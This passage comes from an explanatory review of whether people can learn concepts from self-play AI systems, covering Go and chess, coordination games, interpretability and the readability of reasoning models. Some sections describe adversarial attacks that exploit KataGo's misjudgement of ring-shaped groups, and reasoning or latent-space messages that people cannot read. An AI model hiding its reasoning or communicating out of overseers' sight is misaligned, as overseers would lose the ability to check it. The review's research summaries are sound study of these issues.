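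The results are good evidence that the best human players can learn some of AlphaZero's unusual plans, but weaker evidence that the players learned the same concepts AlphaZero has. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero often combines familiar ideas in positions where people wouldn't think to use them, because it gives less weight to material and switches more readily between sides of the board. If so, these concepts differ only slightly from human ones, and a player who knows less about chess might learn nothing from the same examples.

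### Go players after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence from far more people. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, a program much stronger than any person, to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the best move. The quality of human moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017.

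Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in their collection. Before 2016, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's quality index. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so the gap almost closed.

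Players might have achieved this by memorising the programs' moves. Several results count against that as the full explanation:

- About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too.
- Moves 21 to 50 improved, although by move 21 nearly every game has reached a sequence never played before.
- Players also made better replies after an opponent departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised sequence would no longer help.

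The first result is the least convincing, since a player could have memorised another program's move, which KataGo ranks slightly lower. The later moves are harder to explain by memorisation. These players seem to have learned something they could apply in new positions, as the grandmasters had to in the chess test.

*Computers and chess masters*, a review, describes a natural experiment which suggests that Go players made better moves after 2016 because of the new programs rather than other causes, such as better training in general. Players in the South Korean army, who had no access to the programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also cites research that found larger gains among younger players.

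Some of what players learned is easy to identify. Move 37 was strange because AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge, while Go players learn to play it on the third or fourth, David Silver explains in a first-hand account collected in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would choose the move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Silver now considers the idea part of human Go knowledge.

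Silver also says that over 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero found the joseki people use, which are standard sequences played in the corners, then replaced some with its own. Professionals now study those replacements and play them in top competitions. Joseki are probably among the easiest things to learn from a program, because they are short and anyone can write them down and practise them.

Human Go players' moves were becoming more like the programs' long before anyone could learn from the programs. *Hybrid social learning* describes a study that replayed 300 years of human games and compared the players' moves with those chosen by a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The two matched more and more often over time, and the agreement rose steeply after 2017, when such a program became public. The steep rise is consistent with people learning from the programs, but the earlier rise suggests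 that people and self-taught programs were finding some of the same good moves independently.

### More fights left unsettled

Move quality doesn't show what players are doing differently. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a measure of how entangled a position is, called strategic tension. The measure treats each group of stones and each contested area as a point in a network. Two points are strongly linked if they are close together and a randomly placed stone tends to change who is likely to control both. The tension is the network's largest eigenvalue, which grows when many points affect one another.

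If four groups of stones are in two separate fights, and the two groups in each fight are linked with strength 1, the tension is 1. If all four groups affect each other with the same strength, the tension rises to 3. A player in the first position can deal with one fight at a time, but in the second every move affects all four groups.

In professional games, tension was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed high. Cerioli and colleagues argue that ordinary improvement can't explain this, because stronger amateurs have lower tension than beginners. Beginners crowd their stones together and start fights they can't settle, whereas modern professionals leave several parts of the board open at once, as strong programs do. Professionals still make more mistakes as these fights build up, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low.

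The timing only partly fits the title's claim. Cerioli and colleagues connect the rise after 2008 with early programs such as Crazy Stone, but those programs were well below professional strength, so it is hard to see what top players would have learned from them. The comparison across ranks covers only beginners to strong amateurs, so it may not hold among professionals. The peak after AlphaGo is better evidence. It suggests that players changed which positions they were willing to enter, as well as memorising particular moves.

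### Passing a machine's strategy on

A concept that one expert learns could be lost if other people can't learn it from that expert. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested this with 1,155 people and a simple game. Players made ten moves through a network of nodes, and each link they followed changed their score by between −50 and +400 points. They could see only the links leading out of nodes they had visited.

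A player who avoided losses could earn 200 points per move, or 2,000 over ten moves. A player who accepted three losses of 50 at the start could reach the links worth 400, for a maximum of 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650. A program found this strategy in about five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks, while people in the first generation tried six.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first eight players were machines. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five earlier players, picked one to learn from and watched that player's moves. Nobody received an explanation. Every network was new, so copying a route wouldn't work.

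Without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. People learned it in every population that had started with machines. It lasted through all later generations in nine of these 15 populations and died out in the other six. About 87% of participants chose to learn from the highest scorer, which helped the strategy persist. In each generation, about 30% to 50% wrote that they had accepted losses on purpose, which means that many participants could state the strategy as well as follow it.

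Even so, the benefit shrank as the strategy passed from person to person. Populations that had started with machines outscored the others by about 405 points per network in the first generation of learners and by about 229 in the last.

This strategy was very hard for people to find but easy to learn, so the difficulty of finding a concept is a poor guide to whether people can understand it. But the idea behind this strategy, accepting a loss now for a gain later, is already familiar and easy to state in one sentence. AlphaZero's plans are much harder to summarise.

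Brinkmann and colleagues chose the game to suit their question. In pilot studies, people found the simpler strategies without help, but strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves were too complex to learn and pass on. In a computer simulation, strategies that were hard to pass on died out, especially when learners couldn't easily tell who was doing well.

AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, may contain knowledge that people cannot learn. Brinkmann and colleagues classify what it discovered as unlearnable because it has not yet given scientists new intuitions about how proteins fold. But scientists could also lack these intuitions because nobody has found the right examples to teach from. Schut and colleagues had to find such examples before the grandmasters could learn anything from AlphaZero's network.

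## Where do self-play agents part from human categories and conventions?

Most of the evidence that people can learn from self-taught programs comes from chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss and an optimal strategy is safe to use against anyone. In a cooperative game, several ways of playing may be equally good, and the right one depends on the partner, so self-play may settle on one that no person uses. The strongest Go programs differed from people in another way, by misjudging a category of position that amateurs read correctly.

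### Why the partner matters in some games

The table shows two small games. In both, the first player chooses A or B and the second player chooses X, Y or Z.

| Choices | Competitive game: the second player pays the first | Cooperative game: each player earns |
|---|---|---|
| A and X | 1 | 1 |
| A and Y | 1 | 0 |
| B and X | 1 | 0 |
| B and Y | 1 | 1 |
| A and Z | 3 | 0 |
| B and Z | 2 | 0 |

Suppose one pair of agents trains together and settles on A and X, while another pair settles on B and Y. If the pairs swap partners, the payment in the competitive game is still 1. In the cooperative game, both pairs earned the maximum before the swap but earn nothing after it.

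In a cooperative game, one player's mistake can hurt both players, but in a competitive game it only helps the opponent. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) suggest in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that this is why programs that never played people in training can still beat them at games like Go.

The pair A and X is a convention in Lewis's sense, and B and Y would have worked just as well. Signalling agents end up with arbitrary codes for the same reason. Self-play is good at finding a convention, but nothing in it favours the one people use.

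### Two cooks in one kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and make as much onion soup as they can. The researchers trained some agents by self-play, separately for each of five kitchens. They also recorded people playing together, trained a network to imitate them, and trained another agent with this imitator as its partner.

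The self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves, but much worse with a second model that imitated people, which the researchers had built from recordings they had held back. The agent that had practised with an imitated person did better with this second model than the self-play agents did.

The pattern was weaker with 60 real people. The agent that had practised with the imitator earned more than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the researchers had excluded 41 games, many because the person seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

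In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents acted as if traffic should go round in one direction, and kept bumping into their human partners until the humans gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and waited for soup from it while the person filled the other. People often worked out such habits during a game and adjusted, which may be why the gap was smaller than in simulation. Both habits were new to the players, but they involved only familiar things such as pots and directions.

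### Private signals in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. They work together to play cards of five colours in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points, and lose if they make three mistakes. A player can spend a turn telling a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. Experienced partners often agree on an extra meaning for a hint, such as "play this card now".

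Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that self-play agents develop private meanings for hints. One agent hinted at a certain colour to tell its partner "discard your first card". A separately trained agent took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

The proposed remedy is easiest to see in a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull a lever and earn points only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play agents learn to pull one of the nine, but strangers who each pick one of those at random match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 points on average. The tenth lever is the only one that both can single out without having met, so they should pull it and earn 0.9.

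If J is the expected score and π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over every relabelling φ that leaves the rules unchanged. In Hanabi, φ swaps the colours. An agent whose partner may see red cards as blue can't use "red" as a private signal.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents by each method, with different random starting points and network designs, and paired them up.

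| Training method | Score with itself | Score with the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, plus practice at predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play, plus the same practice | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Unlike the self-play agents that had failed with each other, this one scored 20.99 with copies that differed only in their random starting point. Agents can therefore agree with one another and still confuse people, so agreement between similar networks is weak evidence that people could read them.

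Other-play removes only the conventions that depend on telling the colours apart, so one agent trained with it still used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". The researchers also had to specify which relabellings leave the game unchanged, though *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a successor method that learns them.

A person could learn any of these signals from a single sentence. "Discard your first card" is a familiar idea to people, and only its link to a colour is strange. In Hanabi, as in the kitchens, the agents' conventions differ from people's, but it isn't clear that their concepts do.

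### Diplomacy with and without human games

Diplomacy allows a cleaner comparison because it has both a competitive version and a partly cooperative one. In the full game, seven players fight over a map of Europe and reveal their orders at the same time. One player's army can support another's attack, but only if their orders match exactly. In the version researchers use, the players can't talk.

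In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA to play Diplomacy without any human games. In a two-player version, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck. They then trained DORA for the seven-player game, where a player who does as well as everyone else scores 14.3%, and compared it with SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games.

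| One player | Six others | The one player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | A second DORA, trained separately | 7.5% |
| The second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did far worse among DORAs than DORA did among SearchBots, so DORA was not simply weak. The two DORAs also did badly with each other, although they differed only in their random starting points. Self-play had produced at least two incompatible ways to play, so a person who learned to play alongside one DORA might do no better alongside the other.

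Starting from human games didn't fully solve the problem. An agent that began as an imitator of people and continued with self-play drifted away from human moves as it trained. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore penalised the drift. Their agent, Diplodocus, maximises

u(π) − λ · D(π, τ)

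where u is the expected score, D is the distance between the agent's choice of moves π and an imitator's choice τ, and λ sets how much that distance matters.

Two versions of Diplodocus, DORA and a fourth agent then played in 200 games, each with one agent and six people. The two versions averaged 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among the 43 players with at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus plays better than the best people. Still, DORA did no better than an ordinary player in this group, although the same method had beaten experts in the two-player game.

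### Playing with people in 2025 and 2026

Several groups have since tried to prepare agents for human partners by giving them more varied practice. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that, in one kitchen, people scored higher with an agent that had practised several conventions than with an expert human partner, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.045).

Carroll and colleagues suggested that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general habits, closer to human ones. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes a similar approach that takes an agent's practice partners from self-play across many generated kitchens. When 73 people played with agents from six methods in two of the original kitchens, this method's agents did best.

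In a test reported in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played with agents that had practised with varied, imperfect partners. Human-agent teams still generally scored lower than teams of two agents. The paper attributes this gap to differences in people's experience of the game. That is plausible, but private habits left over from the agents' training would also lower the mixed teams' scores, and scores alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

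Other agents learn to adapt to whoever they are playing with. In a 119-person study in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), teams with an adaptive agent outscored teams with two other kinds of agent. Such an agent may do well because it can recognize how people play, even if they can't interpret its behavior.

Progress is harder to judge in larger games. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) tests Hanabi agents with networks that imitate people. Such stand-ins are increasingly common because tests with people are expensive, as *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) notes. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) adds that researchers rarely check whether rankings based on artificial partners hold for human partners.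 The gap has clearly narrowed in small kitchen games, but there is much less evidence from human players for games as complex as Hanabi or Diplomacy.

### Circular groups in Go

Two players can have different conventions without either being wrong, but a Go program can be wrong about which stones a player can capture, because the rules decide that. A group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it has a liberty, an empty point next to it. Players call a group alive if the opponent can't capture it.

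Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker to find weaknesses in KataGo, which learned by self-play. The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs can beat the attacker. It won because KataGo badly misjudged the safety of large groups that join up in a ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it lost such a group.

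A Go expert on the team learned the method from the attacker's games and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top KataGo bot. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo had the same weakness, so these programs had converged on a mistake that people don't make.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested in the comments on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* why the network misjudges ring-shaped groups. Since each layer of the network passes information only between neighbouring points, the network may count liberties by keeping a running total that is passed from stone to stone. This works for lines of stones, including branching ones. But if a ring has six liberties, a total that goes round twice reaches 12, and the network judges the group to be much safer than it is. Wu estimated that large rings matter in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training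 put little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. As evidence, he noted that KataGo often stops misjudging a position if someone edits it to break the ring and leaves the rest intact. Wang and colleagues also looked inside the network and found that breaking a ring by changing one stone sharply changed the activity in a small part of one layer. Extra training on ring positions changed the same part, but this doesn't show what that part computes.

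### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of fixing the problem. The first was the KataGo developers' own fix, which added ring positions to the program's training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo for nine rounds against a series of new attackers. For the third, they built a Go program from a transformer, which can connect distant points directly, and trained it on its own games until it played at about the level of top professionals.

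They then trained new attackers against each program. The table shows the results when the defending program made 65,536 search steps per move.

| Defence | Games lost to a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Extra training on ring positions (KataGo of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against attackers | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

The two programs with extra training learned to beat the attackers they trained against, but the new attackers beat them with slightly different rings. Later versions of KataGo may do better.

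The transformer's losses show that Wu's account of neighbouring points can't be the whole explanation, though his point about rare positions could still apply. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the problem, but they can't rule out a more general weakness of neural networks. In self-play, the opponent has the same blind spot and will seldom exploit it, so the program has little chance to discover its mistake.

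### An alien concept or a human one poorly learned?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* notes that Go programs learned only something close to the human concept of living and dead groups, and counts this as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Go has few concepts, and this is among the most basic. If any human concept were natural enough for every strong player to find, it should be this one.

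Still, their concept looks more like a poorly learned human one than an alien one. An alien concept would help an agent win, but this one makes KataGo lose, and winning is the only goal of its training. If Wu is right, the mistake is also easy for people to understand, since anyone who has lost track while counting things in a circle has made it.

The failed defences suggest that the programs lack the general category of a ring that an amateur uses, as well as careful counting. People find the different kinds of ring about equally easy to handle because they can see that each one is a ring. A program that has learned to deal with one kind may still fail on the next, so it seems to have learned only particular shapes.

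This is a practical problem for anyone trying to interpret a network. By Wu's estimate, KataGo's version of "alive" and the human one would differ in fewer than one game in a thousand, much as "green" and "grue" both apply to every emerald seen so far. A probe for living groups would probably score well on ordinary games, so a researcher could reasonably conclude that the network has the human concept. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo to analyse their games for about three years before Wang and colleagues' attacker exposed the difference.

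## How can researchers read concepts that have no human name?

Researchers could check KataGo's concept of a living group against the human one. They also have tools that can locate concepts with no human counterpart and test whether a network uses them, but a person still has to work out what those concepts mean.

### An unnamed chess feature

Suppose a chess network has a feature, K, that is active when a knight can reach two good squares and the opponent's pawns can't guard both. Chess players have no word for this. Their nearest concept is an outpost, roughly a square where enemy pawns can't attack a knight. A researcher who knows about outposts but not K collects 1,000 positions, half of which contain an outpost.

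| | K active | K inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Outpost | 430 | 70 |
| No outpost | 30 | 470 |

If a probe trained to find outposts detected K instead, it would still be right on 900 of the 1,000 positions, and the researcher would probably conclude that the network has the concept of an outpost. A probe for K would do better, but nobody would think to train one unless they already had that concept.

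A sparse autoencoder might find K without labels, but a researcher who looked at the positions where K is most active would probably still name it "outpost", because nearly all positions with K have one. A language model could name K instead, but it learned about chess from human writing and could easily make the same mistake. The best clue that the name is wrong is the 30 positions where K is active without an outpost, which are easy to dismiss as noise.

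*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a feature as the set of inputs that activate it, and a human concept as a set of inputs too. A feature that responds to both tigers and cars may seem to mix two concepts only because people have no word for the combined set.

They also prove that some concepts can't be isolated by requiring several features of a standard autoencoder to be active together. Each feature is active for everything on one side of a flat boundary, so the inputs that activate several features at once form a region with no holes or dents. If the examples of a concept surround other inputs, like a ring around its centre, no such combination can include all the examples and exclude the other inputs, however many features the autoencoder has.

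Researchers can also switch K off to test how it affects the agent's moves. If this lowers the probability of a knight move from 60% to 15%, K matters for that move. But if the position has an outpost, "outpost" would explain the result as well as another interpretation of K does. To decide between them, the researcher has to think of both and find a position where only one applies.

An intervention can also miss part of a concept. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and spinning saws to reach a coin. The researchers edited the network to blind it to saws, and the share of levels it lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they instead made the saws invisible, the unedited agent lost 32.2% of levels to saws, so the edited agent must have had other ways of detecting them.

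### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words for concepts like K. A familiar word encourages people to assume that the machine's concept matches their own. For example, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a language network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded people that what the unit tracked probably differs from the human idea of sentiment.

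A useful word also has the right level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would almost never apply, while "thing" applies to nearly everything. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long description could often replace a new word, but point out that short words are easier to combine, like "house" in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

A machine could surpass people without forming new concepts, by applying familiar ones more accurately or by looking further ahead. Some of AlphaZero's surprising plans, for example, seem to be unusual combinations of ideas that players already had. So the gap between human and machine concepts won't necessarily widen once machines surpass people, although some researchers expect it to because people don't yet know how to do what such machines can do.

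Their method for adding a word to a language model uses the fact that the model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. They add a new word with embedding E and put it in many requests. Each request x comes with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Training then changes only E, to minimise the average of

L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

where L is smaller the more the model favours the preferred answer. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

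The researchers trained three such words into Gemma, Google's language model. The first made it much better at writing answers of a requested length. The second made its answers more varied. Without it, Gemma usually chose 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number. Ten random guesses would find it 69% of the time. With the word, Gemma's guesses were much more varied.

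Both of these words express human concepts. The third was meant to capture Gemma's own standard for a good answer, and the researchers trained it on answers that Gemma had scored high or low. When they used this word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. A request for an extremely not good tiramisu recipe produced a refusal to give unsafe recipes. This fits Gemma's tendency to score refusals low, but the researchers could have found that tendency from the scores alone.

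### Asking a model what a word means

In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a newer version of Gemma to explain its new words. Another model summarised Gemma's answers to 12 questions about each word into a description. The researchers then replaced the word with its description and measured how much of the word's effect on Gemma's behaviour remained. In the table, 0% is Gemma's usual behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

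| Concept | New word | Description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions often worked well, although training had included no definitions. But some synonyms were strange. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median length of answers from Gemini, a stronger Google model, fell from 37 sentences to 4.

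Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call these "machine-only synonyms". They show that a description can work on a model and still mislead a person, who wouldn't take "lack" to mean "brief". To find out whether a description makes a concept readable, researchers would have to test whether people can use it to sort new examples correctly.

The researchers also trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. People can state this rule, but would probably find it hard to recognise such answers by reading them. Requests with the new word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers gave Gemma five examples instead. So people can use a word to get what they want from a model without having learned the concept behind it.

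Asking a model to explain what it has learned isn't reliable either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applies this approach to longer learned inputs and calls it "surprisingly effective", but the model often gave a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant" instead of an explanation. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a model to produce a new word as well as respond to it, which the earlier method didn't do. People can then also check the word's meaning against sentences the model writes with it.

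### Could a new word work without a language?

AlphaZero has no vocabulary, so researchers can't add a word to it or ask AlphaZero what a word means. Unsupervised translation has turned some agents' messages into rough English, but AlphaZero sends no messages to translate. The natural latents theorem doesn't help with K either, because it concerns human concepts in machines.

People can learn a concept from examples and name it afterwards. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk about the chess study, Kim (2023) explains that the researchers showed the four grandmasters only AlphaZero's moves so that a faulty explanation couldn't mislead them. Kim adds that there were some concepts none of the grandmasters learned. However, the lessons were too short to show that people can't learn those concepts.

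Researchers could also connect the game network to a language model. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) taught the made-up words "wug" and "wugs" to a model that handles both pictures and text. Even when the model had learned the words from pictures, it usually continued English sentences with the correct singular or plural form. A language model might similarly learn a word for K from positions where K is active and positions where it isn't.

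But the language model would form its own concept from those positions, and its knowledge of human chess might lead it to answer "outpost" again. Researchers would need to test its explanation on the 100 positions where K and "outpost" differ, and test whether chess players could use the explanation to predict when K is active.

### Does varied training make features readable?

How an agent trains may affect how readable its features are. *Understanding RL Vision* studied agents that play CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels, and found readable features only in agents trained on many of these levels. The paper proposed a "diversity hypothesis": readable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training is varied enough at that level of abstraction.

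They trained two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers then judged how many of eight features in each agent made sense, for instance by consistently responding to the same kind of object. These are the averages:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

An agent trained on only 100 levels can memorise them, and may use a detail in the background to tell how far it is from the end. With 100,000 levels, it has to recognise saws and enemies wherever they appear. People playing the game need these categories too, which may be why the agent's features are readable.

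The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven". The judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and the team stopped collecting judgements once the trend seemed clear. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge found 52.5% of the features readable and the other found 8.75%. Readable features appeared mainly in the layer that detects objects, which fits the hypothesis because CoinRun varies the layout of its objects but has few visual patterns and simple rules. However, when the team made the game's pictures more varied, their attempts to visualise the features still failed.

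Later evidence is mostly indirect. In one set of experiments on CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so agents had no need to treat it as the goal and learned to move right instead of seeking it. KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups, which matter in very few of its games, fits the same pattern. Neither result directly tests whether variety in training makes features readable, and variety could also help an agent form useful features that people have no names for.

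### Reasoning that starts in human language

Language models trained further by reinforcement learning start with human concepts but may come to write less like people. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by rewarding an existing language model for correct answers, without first showing it examples of written reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. Mixing languages is weak evidence of alien concepts, since bilingual people do it too.

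DeepSeek began training its next model, R1, on thousands of examples of more readable reasoning. Some were R1-Zero outputs that people had filtered and corrected, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek as saying this reward caused "a slight degradation" in performance but made the reasoning more readable.

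*Absolute Zero* (2025) goes further by having a model set its own programming problems. In one kind, the model writes inputs for a program, the computer runs the program to get the outputs, and the model then has to work out the program from these examples. The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to this stage of training. The method starts with a pretrained language model, so the system can use human concepts from the beginning, unlike Cowsik and colleagues' learner, which began with random settings.

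Researchers disagree about how unreadable such models' reasoning becomes. In 2025 Jose reported in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsense before giving a clear final answer. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 test with a different company running the model. The share of very unreadable reasoning fell from 20.3% to zero, and correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. Jose accepted that a faulty setup had distorted the original result. The repeat covered only R1, so it doesn't settle the question for R1-Zero or QwQ.

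A comment on *The Unintelligibility is Ours* quotes a strange phrase from OpenAI's o3 model, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this is more efficient than English, and suggests that o3's writing drifted because nothing in its training rewarded a human style.

Stronger models may also be harder for weaker ones to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave weaker models unfinished reasoning from 12 stronger ones and tested whether the weaker models could complete the task. Across 84,000 pieces of reasoning, those from the highest-performing and most efficient models helped the weaker models least. The stronger models may be leaving out steps, so the result doesn't show that their concepts are unfamiliar.

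### Must better reasoning become less readable?

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, offer a mathematical argument that some loss of readability is unavoidable. They measure how far a model has drifted from human language by averaging this quantity over prompts x:

Σ P(z, y | x) log [ P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ]

Here P is the probability that people would write reasoning z followed by answer y, and π is the model's probability of doing so. Training a model to copy a fixed set of written examples limits how large this quantity can get. Rewarding only correct answers doesn't limit it, because the reward doesn't depend on z.

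They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach, and suggest that developers can't make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance. But the measure of drift also rises when a model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose people answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes the same reasoning as they do but is right 99.9% of the time. Its drift is about 0.37. At 99.9999% accuracy, drift is about 1.06, and it keeps growing as errors become rarer, even though the reasoning is no harder to read.

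Sullivan and Koller reply that if reasoning that leads people to a wrong answer now leads to the right one, its meaning must have changed. That may be true of some problems, but a model could also improve by choosing good human reasoning more often. This would also count as drift under the proof, so the proof doesn't show that better reasoning has to be less readable.

Their experiments are more informative. They trained three small language models on school maths problems, either by copying worked solutions or by reinforcement learning. Other models then tried to guess each answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. Llama and Gemma, which were poor at the task beforehand, produced reasoning that was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after copying. Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no difference.

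This fits the idea that drift happens when a model has to discover new ways of solving problems. But the three models differ in other ways, and no people took part in the reading test. Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning from different random starting points were also worse at following each other's reasoning than models trained by copying were, so learning to read one might not help much with reading another.

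Even fluent English can hide a change in meaning. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, a model confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. A reader who gives these familiar words their usual meanings would misunderstand the calculation.

### Agents that exchange internal activity

Some agents communicate without words. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) had one language model plan a household task in a text-based game and another carry it out. The second model received the first model's internal activity as it wrote the plan, instead of the written plan. A small extra network adjusted this activity for the second model.

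With LLaMA, a language model from Meta, the second model completed 70.9% of unfamiliar tasks this way, compared with 60.8% when it received the written plan and 58.4% with no message. However, a version trained differently on full written plans reached 70.8%, so the method had almost no advantage over the best use of text. Its main benefit may be speed, because the researchers could compress the messages to as few as eight steps, which made communication up to 24 times faster.

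These messages are probably still close to human concepts, because the sender had learned from human text and training penalised the receiver for behaving very differently from how it would with the English plan. In the uncompressed version, people could read the plan that the activity came from. The compressed messages have no accompanying text, so researchers would have to study them with probes or autoencoders.

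*The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys the growing number of ways AI models use their internal activity to reason and communicate. Models that do this don't have to turn every step into words and can preserve more detail, but people can't read the activity directly. If agents trained from scratch communicated this way, their messages might have no link to human language.

### Choosing when to make a system readable

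A developer can try to make a system readable before, during or after training.

| Option | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Begin with human text | The system starts with words and concepts that people know | It no longer learns without human data, and its use of words may still drift |
| Reward readable output | Its reasoning is easier to follow | It may perform slightly worse, and clear writing may not reflect its internal concepts |
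| Translate afterwards | Training doesn't have to change | Researchers have to study each network, and people may not be able to learn the result |

For a system that will work with people in ordinary language, it makes sense to start training on human text and reward readable reasoning, as DeepSeek did with R1. DeepSeek reported only a small loss of performance. But neither step guarantees that the system reaches its answers through the reasoning it writes, so researchers would still need to examine its internal computation.

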